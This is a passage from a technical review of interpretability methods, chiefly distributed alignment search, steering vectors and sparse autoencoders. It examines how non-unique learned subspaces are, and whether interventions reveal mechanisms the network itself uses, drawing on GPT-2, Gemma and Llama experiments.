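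For a k-dimensional subspace, the largest possible mean effect is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. When all pairs share one direction of w, only one eigenvalue is positive, and the maximum is the same for every k < n, where n is the dimension of the whole state. The best subspace then consists of the top eigenvector and k − 1 other directions that add nothing to the effect. For n = 4,096 and k = 16, the choice of these other directions leaves 61,185 of the original 65,280 parameters free. So even maximizing the mean effect gives a unique subspace only at k = 1.

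Steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to the hidden state to change how a model behaves, have a simpler form of the same problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) points out that adding any disconnected direction to a steering vector leaves its first-order effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well. Swaps are more restrictive because the same direction determines both what to copy from the source and where to move the base. In the three-neuron network, adding half of the first neuron's direction to the third's gives (1, 0, 2)/√5, whose factor is 1.2 instead of 1.

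### When more data helps

Suppose that the researcher wants the swap along d to match whole-state patching on every pair and not just on average. Each pair then supplies an equation of its own,

(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ) = wᵀΔ.

In the three-neuron network, adding more pairs leaves the curve of solutions unchanged, no matter how many are added. Every pair has the same w and the same Δ apart from a scale that cancels, so every pair gives the same equation.

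A different kind of pair helps. Suppose that on some inputs the first neuron stays at 0, so that the states of two such inputs differ by a multiple of (0, 0, 1). These pairs require v3(2v2 + v3) = 1. Subtracting this from the original equation gives v1 = 0, which rules out the diagonal and leaves only two lines, one along the third neuron and one along the output weights (0, 2, 1).

Adding more pairs like these will never rule out the output weights, because a direction parallel to w satisfies the equation whatever Δ is. To rule them out, the researcher needs inputs on which the rest of the network uses the state differently. If the output weights were (0, −2, 1) in some contexts, swapping along (0, 2, 1) would have a factor of −0.6 there, while the third neuron would still have a factor of 1. If every pair changes the state along a single direction, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call a single code,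 that direction also always satisfies the equation.

So the number of independent changes matters more than the number of pairs. If all pairs share the direction of w and their changes Δ span m dimensions, with m smaller than n, the solutions generally have n − 1 − m free parameters. In the example, m = 1 leaves a curve and m = 2 leaves separate lines. If the changes span all n dimensions, the direction of w is the only solution, but it describes how later layers use the state rather than how the input changes it.

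A shared w is realistic. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that w points in almost exactly the same direction for every pair at the last hidden state before the output, if the task has only two possible answers and the model does not cap its final scores. Many of their tasks have 400 training pairs, which consist of 200 pairs plus the same 200 with base and source exchanged. Exchanging the two gives the same equation, so there are at most 200 different equations. In a state of 4,096 numbers, these equations leave at least 3,895 free parameters. Held-out pairs rule out many of these solutions only if they change the state in directions that the training pairs did not cover.

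Training on one pair is the extreme case. Makelov and colleagues did this in an experiment on factual recall. Wu and colleagues objected that many directions would probably fit, and that the search had tested only a dummy algorithm that always returns the source's answer. A subspace that also worked on new facts would be evidence for a more interesting algorithm.

*Generalized phase retrieval* (Wang and Xu, 2016) helps estimate how many pairs would be enough if they were independent. It studies a closely related problem, recovering an unknown vector x from known values of xᵀAx for several matrices A. If the matrices are generic, meaning that they have no special relation to one another, 2n − 1 equations determine a vector in n real dimensions up to its sign. For three neurons that means five equations, and for 4,096 it means 8,191. No set of many fewer than 2n equations can do this for every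 vector. These figures are only a guide for DAS, because the matrices that come from one network and one task are far from generic. This is also why repeated equations are such a problem.

Independent pairs can also leave no one-dimensional solution. Take two pairs, one with w and Δ both equal to (1, 0) and the other with both equal to (0, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each. No single direction achieves more than half of that on average, because any gain on one pair is an equal loss on the other. The correct subspace is two-dimensional, and a one-dimensional search would return a compromise that the researcher could easily mistake for a weakly represented variable.

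### Limits of the first-order picture

The formula for the three-neuron network is exact because the network is linear. In a real network, w changes as the state moves, so the formula's prediction for swapping a single direction has a second-order error. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked how much this matters. At the last state before the output, the trace of M was typically within 0.05% to 3.8% of the measured effect of whole-state patching, depending on the model. The largest effect found by an exact search was typically 96% to 100% of the top eigenvalue. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which flattens large output scores with a soft cap. In that model, the largest effect exceeded the top eigenvalue in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after they removed the cap.

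A second limit is that the range theorem concerns an average, which can match the target even when every pair misses it. Tanyel and Ayvaz construct two pairs, each with a target of 1. One direction has an effect of 2 on the first pair and 0 on the second, so its mean effect is 1. Minimising the squared error pair by pair avoids this direction, but gives a mean effect of about 0.71. Cross-entropy isn't a function of the mean either. When the model already gives the base's answer almost no probability, lowering it further reduces the loss very little, and the search stops before reaching the top eigenvector.

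The approximation is weakest in earlier layers, where the effect of the swap must still pass through attention, which carries information between token positions, before it reaches the output. If a later position gives only 1% of its attention to the swapped one, small changes in the attention score have little effect, but an increase of about 4.6 raises the share to roughly half. The gradient at the midpoint can miss such a jump. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region that a change in the input could reach, and at 4,894 of them at least one DAS run exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The top eigenvalue is therefore not an upper bound inside a language model, and the equations alone are not enough to determine how many subspaces pass there.

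## How much non-uniqueness has been found in trained networks?

In a very small network, researchers can test every candidate explanation and count the ones that pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks trained on logic gates and almost never found just one. Language models are too large for this, so researchers can only repeat a search and compare the results, and few have done so.

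### Counts in tiny networks

The main example is XOR, a function of two inputs, A and B, that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B", and returns 1 if only the first is true. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", and returns 1 if either is true. Their intermediate variables differ, so they are competing accounts of what a network might compute. Méloux and colleagues count 56 XOR formulas of up to three levels.

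Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR without error. They tried every way of placing the intermediate variables of two candidate algorithms in the network. Each placement, which they call a mapping, assigns a group of neurons to each variable and specifies which activations stand for 0 and which for 1. They kept the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of exactly 1 and discarded any contained in a larger mapping. This left 159 mappings, including several for each algorithm, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where its variables are.

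They also searched in the opposite order, starting from circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits and an average of 535.8 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 readings in total. This test is easier to pass than IIA because it involves no swaps and only requires a neuron's activations to be consistent with the gate's output.

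The number of explanations found grows quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues kept the search manageable by testing only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network.

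Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer on one to six gates at once, expecting that training on more gates would make the networks use their neurons more efficiently. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant change after that. Adding noise to the training inputs had no significant effect on the number of mappings.

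These searches covered groups of neurons, not rotated subspaces, so 159 is not an estimate of how many solutions DAS would have in this network. Each group of neurons spans a subspace, so allowing rotations can only add candidates. Six neurons have 63 non-empty subsets, while even a three-neuron layer has infinitely many one-dimensional subspaces. But two mappings can use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 0 or 1. A DAS swap does not depend on that labeling, so the 159 mappings may correspond to fewer subspaces.

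The test is also weak because it has so few distinct inputs. Apart from noise, two binary inputs have four combinations, which give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. A language task can supply far more independent changes, which can eliminate solutions, but a language model also has far more dimensions in which to find solutions. It's therefore hard to tell from the XOR results alone whether the problem gets better or worse with scale.

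Méloux and colleagues tried to address the small size of their XOR networks by also testing a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its layers have 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last four layers. Those four layers are about the size of the XOR networks, though, so this is closer to a repetition of the first experiment than a test of scale. They argue that anyone who expects non-uniqueness to disappear in large models needs to show why, which is fair, but it leaves open whether it does disappear.

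### Repeated searches in language models

Non-uniqueness can be measured by running DAS many times on the same variable from different random starts and computing the principal angles between the learned subspaces. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for single directions at the last hidden state and found nearly the same direction each time. There appears to be no large comparison of this kind for higher-dimensional subspaces deeper inside a model. Researchers often train from several random starts, but they usually report how much the scores vary, not how much the subspaces overlap.

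The closest result comes from Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*. They studied Gemma4-12B on arithmetic problems such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, either typed or shown as a picture. They used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace for the answer among the 3,840 dimensions of layer 43, with three seeds for each combination of format and operation. Swapping the values in this subspace made the model write the complete target number in 69% to 86% of cases.

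The subspaces for addition and subtraction had an average squared cosine of 0.45, and subspaces found for the same variable with different seeds overlapped more. Two random subspaces of this size would average 0.006, so the runs clearly found related subspaces, though these may still differ a good deal. An average of 0.45 could mean that two subspaces share about ten dimensions and are perpendicular in the other twelve, or that all 22 principal angles are about 48 degrees.

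The chance level of 0.006 is also too low for this comparison. Every run started from a random subspace within the directions along which the hidden states vary most, which together explain 90% of the variance. Two such runs start closer together than two random subspaces of the whole space. Juan and colleagues' results on text addition give one indication of how much this matters. The trained subspaces overlapped 42 times as much as chance with the directions the output layer uses to tell the ten digits apart, but untrained subspaces from the same high-variance region already overlapped 24 times as much as chance. Feucht and colleagues start their searches the same way, so a fair baseline for either study would use untrained subspaces from that region.

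Two subspaces can overlap heavily and still function differently. The output layer needs nine dimensions to distinguish ten digits. When Juan and colleagues removed these nine from the text-addition subspace, the success rate fell from 83% to below 1%, while removing nine random dimensions left it at 63%. The digit dimensions accounted for only about 10% of the subspace's total squared length, so the subspaces with and without them have an average squared cosine of about 0.9, which makes them nearly identical by the usual measure of overlap.

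Subspaces from different seeds can also be compared on a task that the search did not use. Juan and colleagues applied the three text-addition subspaces to additions shown as images. The subspaces recovered 26%, 32% and 36% of the effect of a subspace trained on images, although their scores on text were within about 6% of one another. Identical subspaces would have given identical results. But if the comparison used the standard 128 test pairs, the best and worst differ by only about nine pairs, which is weak evidence that the runs found different subspaces.

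In Juan and colleagues' second model, Ministral-3-14B, the scores agree even more closely. For text addition, the three seeds had accuracies of 0.326, 0.326 and 0.324 when the model received the correct earlier digits. Different subspaces can have equal scores, and Juan and colleagues avoid describing the subspace as "the unique or fully sufficient causal state for the answer".

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) ran its DAS experiments with three seeds and reached the same qualitative conclusions each time. But running the same code with the same seed on a different graphics processor changed both the number of swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism and how well the paper's detectors identified them. Some detector scores changed by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to differences in the numerical optimisation, and reports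 only averages over many configurations.

### When every candidate gets full marks

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts in which one object has two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. They trained DAS to find a subspace that controls which colour the model reports. On Qwen2.5-3B, swapping the learned subspace at layer 34 changed the model's answer from the real colour to the painted one at the following rates.

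| Subspace | Rate |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.58 |
| Learned, k = 1 | 0.88 |
| Learned, k = 2 | 0.97 |
| Learned, k = 4 | 1.00 |
| Learned, k = 8 | 1.00 |
| Learned, k = 16 | 1.00 |

The score is at its maximum from k = 4 onwards, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these subspaces to another. The 16-dimensional subspace might contain the four-dimensional one plus twelve directions that do nothing, or it might work in some other way. Steele and colleagues treat the random direction's 0.58 as leakage from the swap and count only the margin above it.

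How soon this happens depends on the task, because fewer subspaces score perfectly by chance when there are more possible answers. These texts had only four colours, whereas the arithmetic problems given to Gemma had a hundred possible answers. In two of the four arithmetic conditions, 16 dimensions scored less than 90% as high as 32 dimensions.

Accuracy can also hide differences in the size of an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 1,103 cases at the last hidden state in which DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state. In 317 of them, both methods got every test pair right, so accuracy did not reveal that DAS had overshot. In another 555, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching. Patching the whole state at this layer reproduces the network's own answer to the source input, so in about half of the cases the learned direction gave the right answer more often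 than the network itself does. This is a reason to be suspicious of the direction as an explanation of how the network works.

### Subspaces for related variables

Subspaces that work on tasks they were not trained for are some of the best evidence that DAS finds something stable. Steele and colleagues trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as "if things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it to others, such as beliefs and memories. In the original context it changed the colour every time. In the others it succeeded in 79% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 28% to 38% for random subspaces of the same size. A subspace that relied only on quirks of its training sentences would probably not transfer this well.

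Feucht and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained separate subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The overlap between the output subspaces of different tasks increased around layers 16 to 20 and was well above the average for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. They could also swap states between tasks. For example, copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. Such swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. However, they had to swap the combined span of both tasks' subspaces, so this result doesn't show that either subspace would have been enough alone.

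In Gemma, a subspace trained on addition and applied to subtraction in the same format, or the reverse, recovered 77% of the effect of the native subspace. This is considerably more than an average squared cosine of 0.45 might suggest, so the overlap is only a rough guide to how well one subspace can replace another. Reusing a subspace directly between text and images, for the same operation, recovered only 53%. Juan and colleagues then fitted a rotation and a single scale factor that translate changes in one subspace into changes in the other, and recovery rose to 91%. The two formats appear to arrange numbers in the same way but along different directions. In that case, even a single model has no one "number subspace", although each format does have a real one.

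Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule in which blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. They trained one subspace on the colour the model reports and another on the person it chooses.

| Subspace trained on | Colour changed | Person changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Chosen person | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Both answers depend on the same colour, and a researcher could reasonably say that the model represents it in either subspace. The mean cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces was only 0.11. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model uses different subspaces to report a value and to reason with it. In Falcon3-3B, the mean cosine was 0.17 and the subspaces were less cleanly separated, because the colour subspace also changed the person in 49% of cases.

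The table supports their conclusion better than the cosine does. Each result comes from a single run, so we don't know how far apart two subspaces trained on the same output would be. If two colour subspaces from different seeds also had a mean cosine of 0.11, we couldn't conclude anything about reporting and reasoning from the low overlap.

### Steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath claim that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and they base this claim on disconnected directions. To first order, these directions make up the null space of the matrix that lists how fast each of the model's output scores changes as each neuron changes.

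The argument needs directions in the hidden state that don't affect the output, and a language model may not have any. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that a typical model has about 50,000 output scores and between 2,000 and 8,000 neurons in its hidden state, so the matrix relating them can have a null space that contains only zero. They reply that the matrix has a low effective rank, which means that most directions have very little effect, but this needs to be measured. If a task has two possible answers scored by their log odds, the output is a single number, and on any given input every direction perpendicular to its gradient has no first-order effect.

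To measure how much adding a perpendicular vector changes a model's output, researchers computed steering vectors for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states for 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 and had classifiers rate the resulting text. They measured the change in ratings as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 cutoff under which they treat a change as negligible.

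This result would be impressive if the added vectors were large compared with the steering vectors, but Venkatesh and Kurapath don't give the steering vectors' length. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees. We would then expect a small effect whether or not the model ignores the added direction.

They did run one test with perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, and the result counts against the null-space argument. Adding such a vector moved the scores for the next token 54% to 105% as far as steering did, depending on the trait and model, so these directions clearly do affect the model's output. The classifiers may still give similar ratings, because a random change in the scores need not make a text more or less polite, but that is a weaker claim than the null-space one.

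Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this test differently. They compare it with replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. But the replacement both removes the steering vector's effect and adds a random vector's effect. If these two effects are roughly perpendicular, their sizes combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. For formality in Llama, steering moved the scores by 119 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 64, which predicts about 135 for the replacement, close to the measured 137. So the ratio would be below 1 even if the model responded equally to every direction.

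Their other main experiment compares steering vectors extracted in two ways, as the average difference described above and as the direction of greatest variance in the same data. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but Cohen's d between their effects never exceeded 0.26 in size. The vectors differed most for sentiment in Llama, where they point in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but have similar effects (d = 0.19).

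This probably doesn't show two different vectors with the same strong effect. The direction of greatest variance has no natural sign, so the method could just as well have returned its opposite. If the variance vectors strongly affected a trait, reversing their sign should reverse the effect, and roughly half of the ten comparisons should have shown clear disagreement, but none did. A simpler explanation is that at least the variance vectors, and possibly both kinds, hardly changed the ratings. Cohen's d can't rule this out because it compares one steered model with another rather than with the unsteered model.

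Results for different kinds of prompt are also mixed. Venkatesh and Kurapath report no breakdown when they changed the topic or genre. But for truthfulness and agreeableness, d was about 0.7 on prompts like those used to extract the vectors, far above their threshold. They attribute the high values to noisy classifiers.

Finally, they estimate the null space's size from how much hidden states vary, which does not measure the null space. Across 200 prompts, the hidden states varied appreciably in about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. With one hidden state per prompt, 200 hidden states can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of the space would look empty in any model of this size. More importantly, changes along a direction in which these hidden states do not vary may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that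 the low-variation directions match the null space.

Steering vectors may still not be unique, because the first-order argument holds wherever ignored directions exist. The experiments do not show how many such directions there are. A count for steering vectors would also not apply to DAS, because adding an ignored component in DAS changes what the swap copies from the source.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) offers some evidence of stability. It transfers tools such as sentiment probes from one model to another by fitting a map between their hidden states, and repeats this with five seeds, each of which redraws the prompts used to build the tools and fit the maps. For a refusal tool with a map fitted on 16 prompts, average recovery ranged from 99% to 108% across seeds, and 95% of the 500 individual runs reached at least 89%. With a map fitted on ten questions from ARC, a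 set of school science questions, the averages ranged from 14% to 65%. Transferred tools can therefore work consistently across different prompts, at least when the task is easy enough for the amount of data. However, different directions could produce similar effects.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have much more data on how the random seed affects sparse autoencoders, another method for finding directions in hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features or latents, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. It is trained only to reconstruct hidden states accurately with few active features. Researchers work out what each feature stands for after training, whereas in DAS they choose a variable in advance.

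Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same pattern in three language models and on two datasets. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the weights (the L1 penalty) were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the largest weights (TopK). Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the space, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

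*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examined the features that rarely recur when training is repeated with another seed. Together, these features span a subspace of fairly low dimension that does recur. The leading directions computed from one run's unstable features also account well for the corresponding features in other runs. The paper therefore attributes most of the instability to different mixtures within a shared subspace. This is much like the freedom to rotate the axes inside a DAS subspace, except that researchers interpret each axis of a sparse autoencoder as a separate finding.

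Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) provide a possible reason in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a model represents the months as a circle in a plane, an autoencoder that can use only one feature for the month needs a separate direction for each part of the circle. They prove that the minimum number of directions grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error doubles this bound. For a feature that fills three dimensions, halving the error quadruples the bound.

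Allowing two features at once removes this problem, but adding more features can still lower the L1 penalty. Reconstructing a state of length 1 that lies halfway between two perpendicular features requires a weight of 0.71 on each, for a penalty of 1.41. A third feature pointing in the same direction as the state would need a weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that under the L1 penalty, adding directions within a plane can lower the total loss even when two features already span it. In Mistral-7B, they examined 77 features that respond to the names of months, and the 12 most important contributed just 28% of the activation.

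These arguments don't determine where on the circle the directions fall, so another seed could well put them elsewhere. The proof about the penalty doesn't cover TopK autoencoders, which were the less stable kind, but the argument about the number of directions does, because it applies to a fixed limit on active features. If this freedom in placing the directions is the main cause of the instability, it matters a lot to someone who labels individual features and much less to someone using DAS, which only identifies the plane.

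## Does a subspace that passes the test show what the network itself does?

Even a subspace that repeated searches agree on can be misleading, because a swap might change the network's answer through a route the network never uses on its own. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection to DAS in 2023. In their three-neuron network, one neuron has no effect on the output and another normally stays at zero. Swapping along the diagonal between them turns a difference in the first into a change in the second, and so changes the output. They argue that something similar happens in GPT-2 Small.

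### A direction in a block that the model hardly uses

Their test case is a sentence such as "Mary and John had lunch, and John gave a present to", which should end in "Mary". Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2023 how GPT-2 Small finds the right name. Attention heads are the components that carry information between token positions. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and write this into the hidden state at the last position. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read it, attend to the other name and copy it. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

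Makelov and colleagues trained one-dimensional DAS on the 3,072 activations inside that block and, separately, on the 768-number hidden state after layer 8. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the repeated name, "John". The score is the fraction by which the swap reduces the log odds of the right name against the wrong one. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average, and above 100% it favors the wrong one. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

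| Swapped part | Reduction in log odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

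Swapping along the learned direction in the block removes nearly half of the log odds, although swapping the entire block slightly strengthens the right answer. To find out why, Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a part in the null space of the block's output matrix and a part in its row space, which the table calls disconnected and connected. The null space consists of the block's disconnected directions, and the row space consists of the directions perpendicular to them. Swapping along the connected part alone reduces the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect should have stayed about the same if the model passed the name order along the learned direction.

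Other measurements are also consistent with a disconnected direction joined to a dormant one. The two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts will have the strongest effect. Sentences with different name orders lie much further apart along the disconnected part than along the dormant part. The block's output depends only weakly on the name order before the swap, but strongly and in the opposite direction afterwards.

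In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random ones, trained DAS on the random block's activations, and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real block. The direction they found reduced the log odds even more than the original had. The random weights had learned nothing, so the swap must have worked because of the block's position between the heads that write the name order and the heads that read it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two communicating components. The block receives the information, so some disconnected direction will separate the two name orders. Its output matrix can write in any direction, so some other direction can change the answer.

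Using more dimensions does not remove the problem. A 100-dimensional subspace of the real block scored 62% and changed 13% of answers. Makelov and colleagues then split every basis vector into its disconnected and dormant parts and swapped the 200-dimensional span of all the parts. The score fell to 17%, even though this larger subspace contains the original one, because the swap no longer ties the disconnected parts to the dormant ones.

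### A direction that survives the same checks

The result is different for the direction in the hidden state. Every direction there can affect later computation, so Makelov and colleagues could only approximate the disconnected part. The three most important name-copying heads read 192 dimensions, and they treated the other 576 as disconnected. Removing the direction's component in those 576 dimensions lowers the score only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

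About 91% of the direction's length lies in the 192 dimensions, compared with about 50% for a random direction. They also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine with the learned direction was 0.78. They looked for components that write different values along the learned direction when the name order changes, and found only the heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

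This is good evidence that DAS can find a direction the network uses. But most of the evidence comes from outside DAS, and it relies on an earlier analysis of the circuit, which researchers rarely have. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the hidden state, to which every component at a position adds its output, and checking any result by other means.

Their argument also applies to editing facts. ROME replaces a fact in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands, by making a small change to one feed-forward weight matrix. Hase and colleagues had found that it works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely reproduce ROME's edits with an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the new answer gained less than a thousandth of the probability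 it could have gained. An edit is meant to change the model, so it is fine for it to work by opening a dormant route. But its success does not show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues, including several developers of DAS, accept many of these observations but reject the word "illusion". They argue that the definition also covers good explanations, such as the third neuron of the toy network, which loses 80% of its effect in their calculation. In general, the differences between natural states need not be perpendicular to the directions that later weights map to zero, so a direction that follows those differences will usually have a disconnected part. They agree that directions like the one in GPT-2's feed-forward block are common and call this a simple fact about geometry.

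This is a sound objection to defining an illusion by its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues concede that a change of axes swaps the "illusory" and "faithful" directions in the toy network. Still, the check clearly separates the two GPT-2 directions: the one in the block keeps 29% of its effect and the one in the hidden state keeps 91%, although three quarters of the dimensions in each place count as disconnected.

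Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence. The direction in the block changes only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. Their own study of Alpaca reached an IIA of about 85%. They discount the comparison of how far sentences spread along each part, because activations can track a concept closely without affecting the output. They also don't consider the factual recall experiments a proper use of DAS, because each direction was trained on a single pair.

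They then repeated the name task with 200 training pairs. One-dimensional DAS had an IIA of 70% on the hidden state after layer 8 and 4% on the activations inside the feed-forward block, nearly the same as before. IIA stayed at about 0% on the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward blocks in every layer. Within layer 8, it was about 11% for the incoming hidden state, 48% for the output of the attention heads and 69% for the outgoing hidden state. A researcher comparing these scores in the usual way would have no reason to pick the feed-forward block and would conclude that the attention heads of layer 8 add most of the information about name order, which agrees with Wang and colleagues.

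On the name task, the disputed direction never passed the test that DAS normally uses. Makelov and colleagues can still argue for a graded score because several components may share a job, but that argument does not provide an example of high IIA on new sentences with a spurious cause. Their factual-recall directions did change answers, but only on the pair used for training.

The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published at a conference in 2024.

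### Unused or cancelling?

Researchers still disagree about how to describe a block that has almost no effect as a whole but contains a direction that has a larger one. The model may not use the block for this task, or the block may contain two subspaces that both carry the name order and whose effects cancel, so that after a swap along one of them they no longer cancel.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a small example of cancellation. A network's output is h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4, and its answer depends on the output's sign. On natural inputs h1 and h2 are always equal, so they cancel and only h3 and h4 affect the output. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) has an output of 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) has an output of −1. Replacing only the base's h2 with the source's gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is also −1. The swap reproduces the source's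 output by changing h2, although the network normally gets that output from h3 and h4. The paper describes exact cancellation of this kind as unlikely in practical models.

Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about latent causal structure. Their framework tests only whether the network and the algorithm behave alike under the chosen swaps. They acknowledge that it cannot establish that the two have the same structure, and they expect complex networks to have several fully correct descriptions.

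Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation, and that their two kinds of swap lead to conflicting readings. They prefer to read the GPT-2 block as unused because strong features that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common, and because it would be surprising if every block on the path took part. Their best argument is probably the random block, which could contain cancelling subspaces only in the weak sense that any block in that place would.

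### The whole state as a yardstick

In the GPT-2 table, even the well-supported direction changes the answer more than the whole hidden state does (140.7% against 123.6%). To explain where such an excess comes from, Tanyel and Ayvaz treat the effect of whole-state patching as the part that the network itself produces at a location, because this patching involves no learning and transfers everything the network has computed there. By the range theorem, a direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state would have moved the answer back.

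They tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last hidden state before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. One-dimensional DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded this full effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed it. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full effect, depending on the model.

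Then they changed only the training objective, from cross-entropy to squared error. Unlike cross-entropy, squared error can use the full effect as its target. Training with it from the same starting directions ended a median of 3% away from that target.

DAS still exceeded the full effect in all 84 cases when the pairs differed only in the noun's number. This control matters because a second feature in the source could counteract the first and reduce the effect of swapping in the whole state. Some of the grammar tasks, for example, change the noun as well as its number, from "minister" to "senators". Using a larger model does not solve the problem either. The largest effect that one direction could have grew by 24% to 41% from the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families.

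Tanyel and Ayvaz studied 78 tasks in six models of up to a billion parameters. They compared the effects of DAS and whole-state patching for each region of a sentence at every second layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. The next table shows some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, mostly on a film review that reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Effects are multiples of the full effect. The whole-state column gives the location's effect when patched alone or its added effect when patched with one other region, whichever was larger on the training pairs. The final column shows how much of the learned effect disappears when the attention weights are held at their values from the base run.

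| Location | Learned direction | Whole state | Lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12, in another sentence | 0.49 | about 0 | 12% |

In layer 10, the model has little left to pass on from "cherished" to later positions, but the learned direction makes those positions attend to the word again. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removes 58% of the excess but only about 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

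"Very" is the last word of "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very", the kind of location where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the hidden state. In the row for "very", patching the whole state has no detectable effect, yet the learned direction achieves half of the full effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 locations where DAS changed the output and whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect. Most of these learned effects were small, with a median of 0.04, so searching the hidden state is safer but still carries some risk.

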